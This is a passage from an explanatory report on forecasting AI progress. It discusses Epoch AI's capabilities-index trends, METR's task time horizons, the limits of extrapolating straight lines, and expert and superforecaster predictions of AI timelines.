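An even simpler approach is to plot the best available score against the date. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows this over a longer period than any single benchmark, since models soon reach the top of most tests. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models, including earlier ones, was 6 points a year.

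Epoch fitted the recent trend to 13 record-setting models, the last of them Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The trend predicts a score of 165.3 for a new record on 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's release began that day, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives its score as 167, close to the forecast and within the interval. For the start of 2027, the trend predicts 170, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.4. The width of that interval equals almost nine months of progress.

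Extending the older trend to Claude Fable 5's release gives a score of about 144, but the model scored 162.5, a difference equal to nearly three years of progress at the old rate. A straight line through past records does not account for new training methods. Epoch's interval allows for scatter around the line but not for another change of slope.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in *time horizons*. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

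The measure accounts for mistakes that accumulate over a long task. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, halving that rate would double its horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour would fail half of all hour-long tasks, and one with a horizon of 16 hours would fail about 4% of them. Real tasks are less uniform, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete.

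METR's task suite is now too easy for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasts also depend on which past period they extend. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. From 16 hours, a year of growth would bring the time horizon to about 275 hours at the faster rate and about 58 hours at the slower rate.

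Both trends can be measured without knowing a model's loss, its training compute or the probabilities of its wrong answers. They reflect the combined effect of larger training runs, better data, reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so they can't show what would happen if one of these stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that the faster growth of its index roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, and that the growth of METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The timing makes reinforcement learning a plausible cause, but other inputs were changing too.

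A rising index also doesn't show what a model can do in a particular job. Epoch's Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### The record of expert forecasts

People can account for changes in training methods that a fitted line misses, but they have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reached this conclusion in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), judging from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This does not show that scaling laws are more accurate, because the two sets of forecasts did not cover the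 same scores over the same periods.

Longer forecasts are harder to judge. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. To meet the definition, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, these dates may also be too late, but a model can improve quickly on benchmarks and still fall short of that definition.
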